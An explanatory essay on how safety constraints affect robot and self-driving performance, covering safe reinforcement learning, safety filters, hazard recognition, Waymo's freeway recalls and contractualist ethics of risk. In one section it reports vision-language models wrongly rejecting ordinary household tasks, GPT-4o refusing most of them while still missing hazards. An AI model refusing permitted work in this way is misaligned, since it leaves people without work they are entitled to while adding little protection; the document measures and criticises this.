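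In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (OpenAI, November 2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued for making this the standard approach. They wrote that nobody can check beforehand which fixed penalty will give the desired safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tests in which a robot has to reach a spot, press a button or push a box among hazards. The researchers trained robots with two standard learning methods, PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table gives the reward of the Lagrangian versions as a share of the reward earned by plain PPO, which ignored the hazards.

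| Tests | PPO with a cost limit | TRPO with a cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 24% | 33% |
| Fewer hazards | 35% | 51% |
| Many hazards | 13% | 15% |
| Four-legged robot only | 0% | 5% |

These are the largest losses in any of the trials described here, but they combine losses that safety makes unavoidable with losses that a better learning method could avoid. The four-legged robot learned to walk well when it had no limit and learned almost nothing useful under one. That is a failure of the learning method, since a robot that can walk can presumably walk around some of the hazards. Nobody knows how well the best safe robot would have performed, so we can't tell how much of the loss was avoidable.

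Ray and his co-authors filled Safety Gym's tests with hazards so that safety and reward would conflict. They also built nine versions without hazards for debugging, but did not use them to score the robots trained under a limit on unsafe steps. Their results therefore don't show how such robots perform in ordinary conditions. The robots that met the limit were also not especially safe, because it allowed 25 unsafe steps in an attempt of 1,000.

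### Household robots that follow instructions

Six years later, the same method gave a much better result. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model under a limit on safety violations, in simulated homes with traps such as narrow corners, clusters of fragile objects and a knife balanced on the edge of a table. The limit was a fifth of the violations committed by a robot trained only to complete its tasks. They also tried a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of violations per attempt.

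| Task | Trained on the task alone | Fixed penalty | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Under the cost limit, violations fell by 84% in total and success rose on every task. The fixed penalty used the same information about safety, but it reduced success on two of the three tasks and left more violations than the cost limit did on all three. A developer who had tried only the fixed penalty might have concluded that safety must lower success at fetching by 15 percentage points.

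The restriction probably made the robot more successful because many violations were also mistakes. A robot wedged in a corner, for example, bumps the wall repeatedly and never reaches the object. For the robot trained on the task alone, attempts with more violations were more likely to fail. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern, with violations in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones. Learning to be safe is therefore partly a way for a clumsy robot to become competent, and a robot that already works well has less to gain from it.

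Zhang and his co-authors scored success and violations but not time, so the safer robot may have been slower. The homes had no people in them, and the test on a real robot was a demonstration that they did not score. The safer robot still committed eight violations per fetching attempt, which someone who puts safety first would not accept.

*VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of retraining because it needs a lot of computation and treats safety as a soft goal. It proposes adding explicit constraints to a finished model instead. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, still retrain the model, but they don't trade reward against violations at every step. Their method learns an estimate of the Hamilton-Jacobi value function and uses it to train for reward alone where the robot can stay safe, and for recovery near unsafe states. Another AI model scores the safety of each scene from images, so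 people don't have to label them.

Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced violations by 57% on average and succeeded 13 percentage points more often than SafeVLA. So at least on those benchmarks, SafeVLA performed worse than a safe robot could, even though it had done better than a robot trained without regard to safety.

Fan and her co-authors retrained a model that already succeeded at its task almost every time. They collected 1,600 attempts and formed 607 pairs in which both attempts started from the same position and succeeded, but only one was safe. They then trained the model to prefer the safe attempt in each pair. Averaged over three training runs, the share of attempts without a safety violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The best of the three retrained models succeeded in every attempt and avoided violations in 94.5% of them, so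 the small average loss in success may be due to chance variation in training.

### Slowing down along the planned path

A filter added after training poses a different problem, because the planner has never learned to work with it. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested one on real robot arms that had learned their tasks by copying people. It works as follows:

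1. The learned planner proposes a short series of arm positions.
2. The system computes the fastest smooth motion through them that the joints allow.
3. A thousand times a second, the filter works out where the person could be, given limits on how fast people move, and where the arm would go if it continued briefly and then braked.
4. If the arm and the person could not meet, or could meet only gently in tasks that allow contact, the arm continues. Otherwise it brakes along the path it was already following.

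The researchers made 30 attempts at each task with the filter and 30 without.

| Task | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Time spent unsafe without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks beside a person | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Taking a block from a person's hand | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| The same, with a vision-language-action model | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Putting a fork into a mouth | 63% | 63% | 85% |
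| Average | 79% | 80% | 56% |

The arm was never in an unsafe state with the filter, while every attempt without it included a violation, so the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from zero to 80%. Each difference in overall success was at most one attempt in 30. With so few attempts, the true average effect could be a loss or a gain of up to about 10 percentage points, but a large loss is unlikely. The scored trials used the mouth of a printed face, though the researchers also tried the fork on a real person.

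The robot succeeded at the sorting task only 43% of the time with a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from the person, compared with 80% when it braked along its path. The planner had learned from 50 demonstrations, all of which kept the arm in roughly the same region. When the control barrier function pushed the arm out of that region, the planner had no examples of what to do next, and it often took several seconds to recover or never did.

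Braking along the path changes only the timing of the arm's motion. The planner receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are almost the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly. Römer and his co-authors left speed out for this reason. If the planner did use speed, braking might disrupt it too.

Their simulation results were less favorable. The arm succeeded in 91% of attempts on average with its original controller. The filter needs a different controller, which moves the joints directly, and switching to it reduced success to 70% before the filter was turned on. With the filter on, success was 69% or 72%, depending on whether the rules allowed gentle contact. Using the filter therefore lowered success by about 20 percentage points compared with the original setup, almost entirely because of the change in controller. Most of that loss came from one task that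 required precision, and a more accurate conversion between controllers might remove it.

Checking the planner's actions one at a time, instead of as a series, reduced success by another 28 points. Both methods used the same safety rules, so the loss was avoidable.

### Obstacles that stay where they are

Braking along the path works when the person moves away. If a box is in the way, the arm will stop in front of it and wait. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, built a filter for obstacles that seldom move:

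1. Copy the arm and the obstacles into a simulator.
2. Choose 1,024 random arm positions close to the current one and check which of them would collide.
3. Cut away the parts of this region where collisions occur, and repeat until a statistical test indicates that at most 2% of what remains would collide.
4. If necessary, shorten the planner's next movement so that it stays inside the region, without changing its direction.
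5. If no region passes the test within 12 rounds, move the arm towards the middle of the last one, away from the obstacles.

They first compared it with RAIL, an earlier filter, on a simulated arm that had to lift a can out of a cluttered bin.

| Filter | Success | Share of time in collision | Average length of an attempt | Share of steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 31.3% | 911 steps | none |
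| RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% | 1,245 steps | 22.5% |
| X-Safe | 66.4% | under 0.1% | 1,057 steps | 54.2% |

X-Safe changed the planner's actions more than twice as often as RAIL, but its success rate fell only a third as much. How often a filter intervenes is therefore a poor measure of how much it reduces performance, because many small corrections can do less harm than a few large ones. The choice of backup action mattered even more. When the researchers replaced the retreat in the last step with a stop, success fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck beside obstacles.

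In each condition, a real robot arm made 25 attempts to put an object in a bin while a cylinder stood in the usual path.

| Condition | Success | Attempts with a collision | Time per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle, no filter | 64% | not applicable | 48.9 s |
| Obstacle, no filter | 52% | 100% | 53.7 s |
| Obstacle, X-Safe | 44% | 0% | 96.6 s |

Success fell from 52% to 44%, a difference of two attempts out of 25, which could easily be chance. The 80% increase in the time the arm took was not chance, and came mostly from moving slowly near the cylinder. The arm's remaining failures were avoidable in principle. The filter moved it away from the cylinder and the planner moved it back, endlessly. Beaudin and her co-authors suggest training the planner with the filter in place, which the theorem on filtered learning also supports. They did not test X-Safe with moving people.

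### Time lost beside a person

Factories often care less about whether a robot arm succeeds than about its cycle time, the time it takes to complete one round of its job. When a person shares the arm's workspace, cycle time depends heavily on whether the safety zone is fixed or changes with the person's distance from the arm.

A hypothetical example using the separation rule for factory arms shows how large the difference can be. The arm described earlier, which needs 1.3 m of clearance at its full speed of 1.0 m/s, moves 10 m in each cycle. A fitter spends 60% of the shift more than 1.3 m from the arm, 30% at 1 m and 10% at 0.6 m.

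| Zone | Average speed | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | 1.0 m/s | 10.0 s |
| Fixed: stop whenever the fitter is within 1.3 m | 0.60 m/s | 16.7 s |
| Adaptive: slow to 0.72 m/s at 1 m and 0.3 m/s at 0.6 m | 0.85 m/s | 11.8 s |

Both zones meet the same rule about stopping in time, so 4.9 s of the fixed zone's 6.7 s delay is avoidable. Avoiding the other 1.8 s would require the fitter to stand further back or the arm to have better brakes. If the fitter never came within 1.3 m, the two zones would perform equally well, so the gain from an adaptive zone depends on how often people come close.

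Römer and colleagues timed a real arm in a similar situation. It took 32.6 s to sort blocks with a person reaching across the table and 21.7 s with nobody there. The filter probably caused much of the difference, but the blocks' starting places may also have contributed, since they were random with the person there and fixed without. The researchers did not report how long the unfiltered arm took beside a person, so the filter's exact effect is unknown. With a control barrier function, which pushed the arm aside, sorting took 35.8 s, so the better method was somewhat faster and also avoided many failures.

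### Ordinary conditions on their own

To measure how much a safety filter reduces performance in ordinary conditions, a trial needs runs without danger, both with the filter and without it. X-Safe's hardware trial did not include a run with the filter on and no obstacle. The filter would probably have slowed the arm somewhat even then, because it also intervened to keep the arm from hitting the table.

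Römer's team tested a robot arm with their system and with a standard one that had no filter. With nobody near, the arm succeeded in 93% of attempts with either system, taking 21.7 s with theirs and 25.2 s with the standard one. The time saved came from the smoother motion that their system computes before filtering, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the filter. But a company buys the whole system, which was faster. This is good evidence that safety need not worsen ordinary performance, though it comes from one task with the blocks always in the same places.

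The losses that better methods removed were mostly failed tasks. These failures happened because a filter interfered with the planner, a penalty was set too high or too low, or a backup action left the arm stuck, and none of these protects anyone. Delays have been harder to remove when a person or an obstacle is close, because an arm that must be able to stop within a short distance has to move slowly. Someone who puts safety first can therefore accept those delays without also accepting failed tasks.

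These results also depend on the filter being given the hazard's location. Römer's filter received the person's position to within a known error, and X-Safe received the cylinder's position. When Beaudin and colleagues instead estimated the cylinder's position from a camera and treated the cylinder as 2 mm larger, the arm still had no collisions in 20 attempts. But a cylinder on a table is much easier to locate than a person behind a door frame.

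## Can a robot tell ordinary conditions from dangerous ones?

A robot can limit its caution to dangerous moments only if it recognises them, and outside trials it usually has to do that from its own sensor data.

### Two scenes that look the same to the filter

Many newer robots plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. An encoder first condenses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which the network uses in place of the image. The representation is meant to keep whatever helps with prediction. If the encoder leaves out information about a small box on the floor, a clear path and a path blocked by the box get the same representation, and a filter that uses it has to treat them alike.

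Mootz and colleagues built this situation in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block stands in a random place. The camera images show the block, but the readings of the ball's position and speed do not. Each action consists of five pushes. An action counts as hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead.

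They then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The block was in the images, but a filter that used the planner's own representation gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. In 484 pairs it blocked the action in both scenes, including the safe one, and in the other 116 it allowed the action in both, including the dangerous one.

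### Overlap

Outside such staged pairs, two images almost never produce the same numbers, so nobody can measure the problem by counting identical representations. Mootz and his co-authors instead sorted representations into 100 groups and actions into nine, both by similarity, and called each pairing of a representation group with an action group a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

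Suppose there are only three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100 = 50%. To reject all ten hazards, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in B and C, including 50 safe actions.

The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j hold a(j) safe actions and b(j) hazards. To accept no hazard, the filter must refuse every cell where b(j) is at least 1, so

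share of safe actions refused ≥ (sum of a(j) over cells with b(j) ≥ 1) / (sum of a(j) over all cells)

The right-hand side is the overlap. This is the minimum for any filter of this kind, and a filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches it.

In the maze, the overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's own representation and 44% to 46% for a separate encoder that the researchers trained only to tell safe actions from hazards. These figures depend on the size of the cells. With 200 cells instead of 100, they fell to about 85% and 37%. If the cells were so small that each held a single action, the overlap would be zero for any representation and therefore uninformative. Overlap is useful for comparing representations at the same cell size, but less useful for predicting how often a robot will stop.

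Most real filters also don't decide cell by cell. A trained filter can separate a safe action from a hazard in the same cell if their representations differ at all, so the minimum doesn't apply to it.

### Setting the threshold from known hazards

A trained filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses it if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing that threshold so that the filter misses only a stated share of hazards:

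1. Collect n hazards that played no part in training the filter.
2. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate δ and work out k = δ(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold.

Mootz and his co-authors had 598 such hazards and chose a miss rate of 2%. Since 0.02 × 599 = 11.98, which rounds down to 11, they used the 11th lowest score as the threshold. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the other 598, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 11/599, or 1.8%.

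An inaccurate filter has the same guarantee as an accurate one, but it will usually block more safe actions.

The number of known hazards limits how low a miss rate the method can guarantee, because k must be at least 1. A 2% miss rate requires 49 hazards, and a miss rate of one in a million requires 999,999. The corridor robot would have to make about 49,000 trips to meet 49 people at the door. The company could ask volunteers to step out on cue, but they might not behave like people hurrying to a meeting.

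A 2% miss rate also applies to each dangerous action separately, and a robot's planner may propose many. If it proposes ten in a day and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

### What a better representation was worth

Mootz and his co-authors set a filter for each of three representations to the 2% level and ran the same planner with each filter. In the table, the share of goals reached covers only the 109 attempts in which the block didn't cut the ball off from its goal, while the share of contacts covers all 150 attempts.

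| Representation used by the filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Attempts ending in a contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 72% | 48% |
| The planner's own | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and contacts fell from 48% of attempts to 7%. In these runs, that filter used a slightly different scoring network, which refused 19% of safe actions. The other two filters had even fewer contacts, but mostly because they kept the ball from making progress. With the planner's own representation, the ball ran out of time in 61% of the attempts where the goal was reachable.

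Factors other than information about the block also mattered. A reference filter given the block's true position refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder, yet the ball reached 74% of its goals. The refusals were counted on random pushes, which are evidently only a rough guide to how much a filter will obstruct a planner moving toward a goal.

The benefit of recognising danger also depends on how strict the designer is.

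| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's own representation | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The better encoder offers no benefit to a designer who can tolerate missing a fifth of all hazards, but at the strictest level it lets the robot perform 39 more of every 100 safe actions. People who put safety first therefore gain the most from better recognition, because without it their robot would refuse most of what it could safely do.

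However, even the best encoder can recover only what the sensors record, so the corridor robot would still lose 2.7 s at the door.

These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The gap between 39% and 72% of goals is 36 attempts out of 109, which is too large to be chance, but a kitchen or a street contains many more things that an encoder could leave out.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

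In the maze, the filter that used the planner's own representation missed about 2% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block. The overall rate was low because most hazards came from the walls, which never move, and the filter missed few of those.

Waymo reports that its robotaxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers driving in the same places would have had 3.77, which makes its rate 82% lower. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Yet on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

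Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, Barmann (2026) quotes a passenger's post about a car that "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops".

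Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 cars. The update was supposed to help the cars recognise construction zones, give those zones more weight against other freeway hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and passengers could take freeway trips again from late July.

The failures came back in the autumn, when Waymo counted eight cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that one tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo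 Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off.

The state called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the ban would last until the company showed that its cars could detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

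On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each seems to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had finished the update for junctions before it filed. At the end of November it still had no remedy for closed lanes and was keeping driverless cars off freeways.

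### Why the average did not settle it

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the closed-lane events. The events therefore added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Even if one of the cars had injured a worker, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 182 injury crashes to 183, and its cars would still have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

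The events were also rare. At half a million trips a week, the fleet made nearly three million trips between 1 October and 9 November, so the 11 events were fewer than four per million trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, since most trips probably weren't near a freeway.

The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the company's software also keeps changing, so the record may not describe the cars now on the road. The crash figures are therefore compatible with the ban, which concerns a particular failure on freeways that two rounds of repairs had not stopped, rather than what usually happens on city streets.

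A regulator has some reason to treat a repeated failure in a fleet more severely than the same number of mistakes by human drivers. If one human driver misreads a line of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so whatever misleads one is likely to mislead others. Seven cars went wrong on a single day in May. The lack of injuries is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one such event in 20 hurt somebody, there would still be a 57% chance that 11 events would hurt nobody.

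But the ban has a drawback that the state doesn't mention in its published reasons. People who would have taken a robotaxi on the freeway now take slower streets or travel with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are in cities, some of those people will be hurt because of the ban. Nobody can work out how many from figures that leave out freeways.

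The ban also resembles the filter that makes one decision per cell. Nearly all of Waymo's freeway trips were presumably safe, but a few led into construction zones. Neither the company nor the state could predict which ones would, so they stopped all freeway trips. The restriction can be narrowed only when the cars, or the people supervising them, get better at telling safe trips from dangerous ones.

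Driving more slowly would not have kept the cars out of the closed lane. In its filing on the spring events, Waymo gave two causes. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, so a rule to slow down in construction zones would not have helped them. Others gave too much priority to avoiding a different freeway hazard, which helped to send them between the cones. A lower speed would have given workers more time to get out of the way and made any impact less severe, but it would also have put a slow car in fast traffic.

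Two of Waymo's other recalls also concern the choice of action more than speed. On faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or were about to stop for a school bus, then drove on while its warning signals were still active. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the repair made under that recall failed, because most of the violations it knows of happened after the repair.

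### Hazards that depend on the context

A closed lane is hard to recognise partly because the road itself hasn't changed. A lane that is safe at noon may be closed by a row of cones at midnight. The police cars on Interstate 280 were an even harder case. In a "traffic break", a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back while a crew clears the road ahead. A robot that considered only distances and speeds would judge the gap beside the patrol car to be a good place to overtake.

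In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the police car anyway. He thinks Waymo's cars are very good in normal conditions and struggle when driving becomes a social activity, with people waving each other through or making up an order as they go. Even a correctly read signal can go out of date. Waymo's recall for junctions followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something blocked its view of the officer.

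Robot arms face the same problem. An arm can safely carry a cube over a laptop, but a cup of coffee carried along the same path could spill. A filter that checks only for collisions treats the two alike. Banning all movement over laptops would prevent such spills, but it would also force the arm to take a needless detour with the cube.

In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets pictures and text together, makes this judgement before the arm moves:

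1. From a picture of the scene and the instruction, decide whether the task is dangerous however carefully the arm does it, as when someone asks it to put a metal cup in a microwave. If so, reject the task.
2. Otherwise, name the pairs of objects that could cause harm and the arrangement to avoid, such as "cup above laptop".
3. Use a depth camera to mark the forbidden space, in this case a column above the laptop.
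4. Steer the object around that space while the arm carries out the task.

Models can mistake ordinary conditions for dangerous ones, or the reverse. Sosa Guzmán and her co-authors compared several models, first with ordinary written instructions and then with a fixed menu of safety functions. Each cell gives the result with written instructions, then with the menu.

| Model | Hazards missed | Tasks wrongly rejected |
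|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0%, 7.5% | 79.8%, 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9%, 60.3% | 25.6%, 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7%, 23.6% | 10.9%, 0.8% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5%, 3.8% | 0%, 0% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o rejected most of the tasks it should have accepted and still missed a quarter of the hazards, so its caution gave little protection. The menu reduced both kinds of error. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the menu nearly eliminated false rejections but made it miss far more hazards. GPT-6, a much newer model, wrongly rejected no tasks and missed few hazards with either method, but cost over four times as much to run as GPT-4o. Models therefore seem to be getting better quickly at recognising hazards from context, at least for household dangers that a person could name at a glance.

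The method relies on a picture taken before the arm starts. If someone moves the laptop halfway through the task, the arm will keep avoiding the laptop's old position.

### When conditions change

Calibration has the same weakness over longer periods. A new hazard is equally likely to take any place in the ranking only if it comes from the same source as the old ones. If the robot moves to another building, the mix of hazards changes and the 2% figure no longer holds.

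Sometimes one can limit the damage. Suppose that no kind of hazard becomes more than r times as large a share of the total as it was during calibration. Then the filter misses at most a share

r × δ

of the new hazards. If the robot moves to a building where one kind is five times as common, a filter calibrated to 2% might miss up to 10%. In the maze, if every hazard had come from the block, the filter with the planner's own representation would have missed about 15%. For a kind of hazard that was absent during calibration, no value of r is large enough, and the filter may miss it every time.

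Conditions can change even if the building stays the same. Mootz and his co-authors calibrated their filters on random pushes, but a planner chooses its pushes to get somewhere and may meet the walls at different speeds and angles. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the planner's actions, and they leave extending it to future work. Seven percent of attempts ended in a contact, compared with 3% for the filter that received the true positions, so there is some room for improvement.

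The obvious remedy is to recalibrate with hazards from the new conditions, but there may be very few. Waymo counted 24 closed-lane events in its filings, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn. The lowest miss rate anyone could guarantee from 24 examples is 1/25, or 4%. Some of the events also involved software that Waymo has since replaced, and the new version may make different mistakes. A company can get more examples by building mock closures on a test track, but the guarantee would then apply only to closures like those, and a real road crew may set out its cones differently.

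## Who gains from speed and who bears the risk

Better recognition can't remove the 2.7 s that the corridor robot loses at the door. Whether the robot should accept that delay depends partly on how the gains and the harm are distributed. If it keeps its speed, everyone waiting for a parcel gets it slightly sooner, but if it hits someone, that person bears the whole injury.

### Everyday choices

Much of the debate about the ethics of driverless cars has concerned trolley problems, in which a crash is unavoidable and the only question is whom the car should hit. In 2018 the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich called such extreme cases a distraction and argued that mundane situations raise the hard questions. One example is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility. Slowing down more makes pedestrians safer but lengthens the trip for everyone in traffic.

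Human drivers judge by feel how fast to approach a crossing, and no single driver's habits make much difference overall. A company has to choose one policy for all its cars at all crossings. If a fleet that makes half a million trips a week loses 10 s at crossings on each trip, the delays add up to about 1,400 hours a week. Approaching slightly faster would recover some of those hours, but over so many crossings it would probably also injure people.

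The company can't escape the choice by copying human drivers, who, Himmelreich notes, give way more or less readily depending on a pedestrian's age, race and income. It can't rely on fear of lawsuits either, because American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependants lose. A company that wanted to limit its payouts would therefore have a reason to drive more carefully in rich districts.

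Himmelreich concludes that a city or society has to agree on the balance. On this view, slower driving can be right, but the public decides how much slower. A vote doesn't guarantee fairness, because the people waiting for parcels probably outnumber the people behind the corridor door and could vote for speed. Whether that would wrong the minority depends on whether many small gains can justify one serious injury.

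### Many short delays and one serious injury

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that they can't. In its example, a man called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station with equipment on his arm, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, but he will be in severe pain throughout. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million.

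His reason comes from contractualism, the theory that people should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so the viewers can't add their objections together. No single viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football is as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of shocks.

In the corridor, this means comparing one person's wait of 2.7 s with another person's broken hip. By that standard, the robot should slow down even if someone steps out only once in ten million trips, a rate at which a calculation of expected cost favours speed. Like a strict priority for safety, this comparison seems to rule out even a slow robot. Scanlon avoids that result by allowing people to do risky things if they take reasonable precautions, because avoiding all risk would restrict everyone's life too much. That is a good defence of having delivery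 robots at all, but it doesn't settle whether slowing down is a reasonable precaution at a door that almost nobody uses.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, had defended the opposite view a year earlier. He thinks that a large enough number of mild headaches is worse than one death, and one of his arguments proceeds by small steps:

1. One death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations.
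2. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly milder injuries.
3. The same holds at every further step, through broken ankles and sprained ankles down to mild headaches.
4. The death is therefore less bad than the headaches at the end of the chain.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to accept one of two uncomfortable claims, either that at some step no number of the milder harms could outweigh the graver one, or that "less bad than" does not carry over from one step to the next.

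His other argument starts from speed limits. A national limit of 50 mph in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and higher limits mostly benefit people through convenience. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose a 50 mph limit. Anyone who does must also decide whether the government is obliged to lower the limit to 40 or 30 mph, or to ban private cars.

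Norcross looks for a difference that would make deaths acceptable for the sake of convenience but not for the relief of headaches. Several of the differences he considers also apply to robots.

- *Nobody knows who the victims will be.* Norcross imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Bombing the city before anyone can find out who they are is no better than making a list of their names first.
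- *The victims share the benefits.* Some do, but others are pedestrians, and exhaust fumes kill people who may never go near a car.
- *The victims accepted the risk.* Children often have no say in how they travel, and many adults can't reach a shop or a doctor except by road.
- *Setting a speed limit only lets people die, which is less bad than killing them.* Even if killing is a hundred times as bad, a hundred times as much convenience could make up for it.

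If Norcross is right, some number of shortened trips would justify an injury at the corridor door, but he offers no way to find that number. At one injury per million trips, the robot would save about 31 days of waiting for each person it hit, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough.

The comparison with speed limits also supports fast robots less than it seems to. Countries that allow high speeds on motorways often impose very low ones outside schools, which is much like having a robot slow down only at the door. And the limits people tolerate may be too high.

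### Judging the risk before anyone is hurt

Contractualists disagree about when people should make their objections. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally defended an *ex post* view, which compares how people will end up and so includes someone with a broken hip. An *ex ante* view compares each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out.

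Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of his examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. The first of two vaccines is certain to save every child but leaves each with a limp. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. About 1,000 will die if doctors use the second, and a death is far worse than a limp, so the ex post view seems to favour the first. Frick favours the second because it gives every child the better prospect.

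The difference matters for the corridor robot. Suppose it delivers 50,000 parcels a year to 500 office workers, and at full speed it would hit someone once in ten million trips. If an hour's delay costs £10 and an injury costs £20,000, as assumed earlier, full speed saves £370 of time a year and causes £100 of expected harm.

| | Ten of the workers use the door | All 500 use it equally |
|---|---|---|
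| Each user's chance of injury in a year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm to each user | £10 | 20p |
| Time saved for each worker | 74p | 74p |

A planner that minimises total expected cost would make the robot go fast in both cases. On the ex ante view, the robot may go fast if everyone uses the door, since everyone gains. If only ten people use it, each of them loses more than £9 so that each of the others can gain 74p, and the robot should slow down.

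This partly answers a dilemma that James (2012) poses in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. If contractualists consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policies, because almost any policy hurts someone. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from a cost-benefit test. Here it differs because the risk falls on a few people.

The ex ante view has the opposite problem when the risk is spread across many people. Suppose 100,000 visitors a year use the door, none of them receives parcels, and the robot would hit one of them every 100,000 trips. That is one injury every two years, or £10,000 of expected harm a year. But each visitor's share is only 10p, less than the 74p that each worker gains. If people can object only on their own behalf, neither the workers' small gains nor the visitors' small risks can be added up. Each worker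 then has a stronger objection than any visitor, so the robot may go fast, even though the total harm is 27 times the total benefit.

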